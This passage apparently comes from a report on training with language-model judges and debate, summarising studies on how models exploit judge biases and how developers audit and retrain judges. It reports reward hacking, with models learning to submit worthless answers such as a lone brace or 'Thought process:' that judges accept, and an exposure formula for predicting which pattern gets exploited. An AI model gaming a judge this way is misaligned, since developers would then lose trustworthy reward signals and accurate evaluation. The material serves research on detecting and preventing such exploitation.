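Part of the reward can come from a source that the judge's biases don't affect. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training in which a rule-based program supplied some of the reward by checking whether outputs were correct. This limits the harm from biases nobody has identified, but it requires answers that a program can check, and developers use debate mainly for tasks where such checks aren't possible.

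### Auditing and retraining the judge

A developer can look for biases before training begins. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether such an audit can predict which one a model will exploit. They trained a small model on mathematics problems without an opponent, using language-model judges that sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each pattern, they calculated its exposure:

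exposure = responses per step × how often the model writes it × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that appears in 0.5% and fools it 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The model should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, although the judge is less likely to accept it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

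When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block a pattern in four further runs, the model exploited another. Exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in three of those runs. In some runs, a pattern with low exposure at the start later replaced the original one because the judge accepted it more often. A single audit before training would miss this switch. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, the kind for which people most need debate.

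The patterns in this experiment were much cruder than a confident tone, and the researchers had to add them to the model's earlier training because it almost never wrote them on its own. The same calculation could still help audit debate. A developer could multiply how often the critic writes in capitals by how often capitals turn a right verdict into a wrong one, and repeat this as training continues.

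Changes in the judge's own output may also be a warning sign. When Kenton and colleagues ran training without an opponent, the judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its evaluations became more superficial. A developer can track response length without knowing the correct answers. However, responses also became shorter in all the experiments with the weakened judge, including those in which debate kept its verdicts more reliable, so length alone can't show that a debater is hacking the judge.

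If an audit finds a problem, the developer can retrain the judge. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the agent's own recent attempts so that the scoring keeps up with new behaviour. The survey describes keeping a judge reliable under sustained training pressure as an open problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports better results from judges trained to reason before scoring. Models trained against these judges kept improving according to a stronger judge, while models trained against judges that did not reason showed severe reward hacking. But the stronger judge was also a language model, so some of the measured improvement could come from biases that both judges share.

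Kenton and colleagues think that, as models improve, debate is more likely to keep working than continual updates to a reward model, because the debater's own abilities help the judge. But debaters may not help the judge correct a bias they can both exploit, so a developer might need to retrain the judge as well as use debate. Retraining requires debates with trustworthy labels, including some in which the better argument is longer or more confident, so that the judge doesn't learn to always penalise length or confidence.
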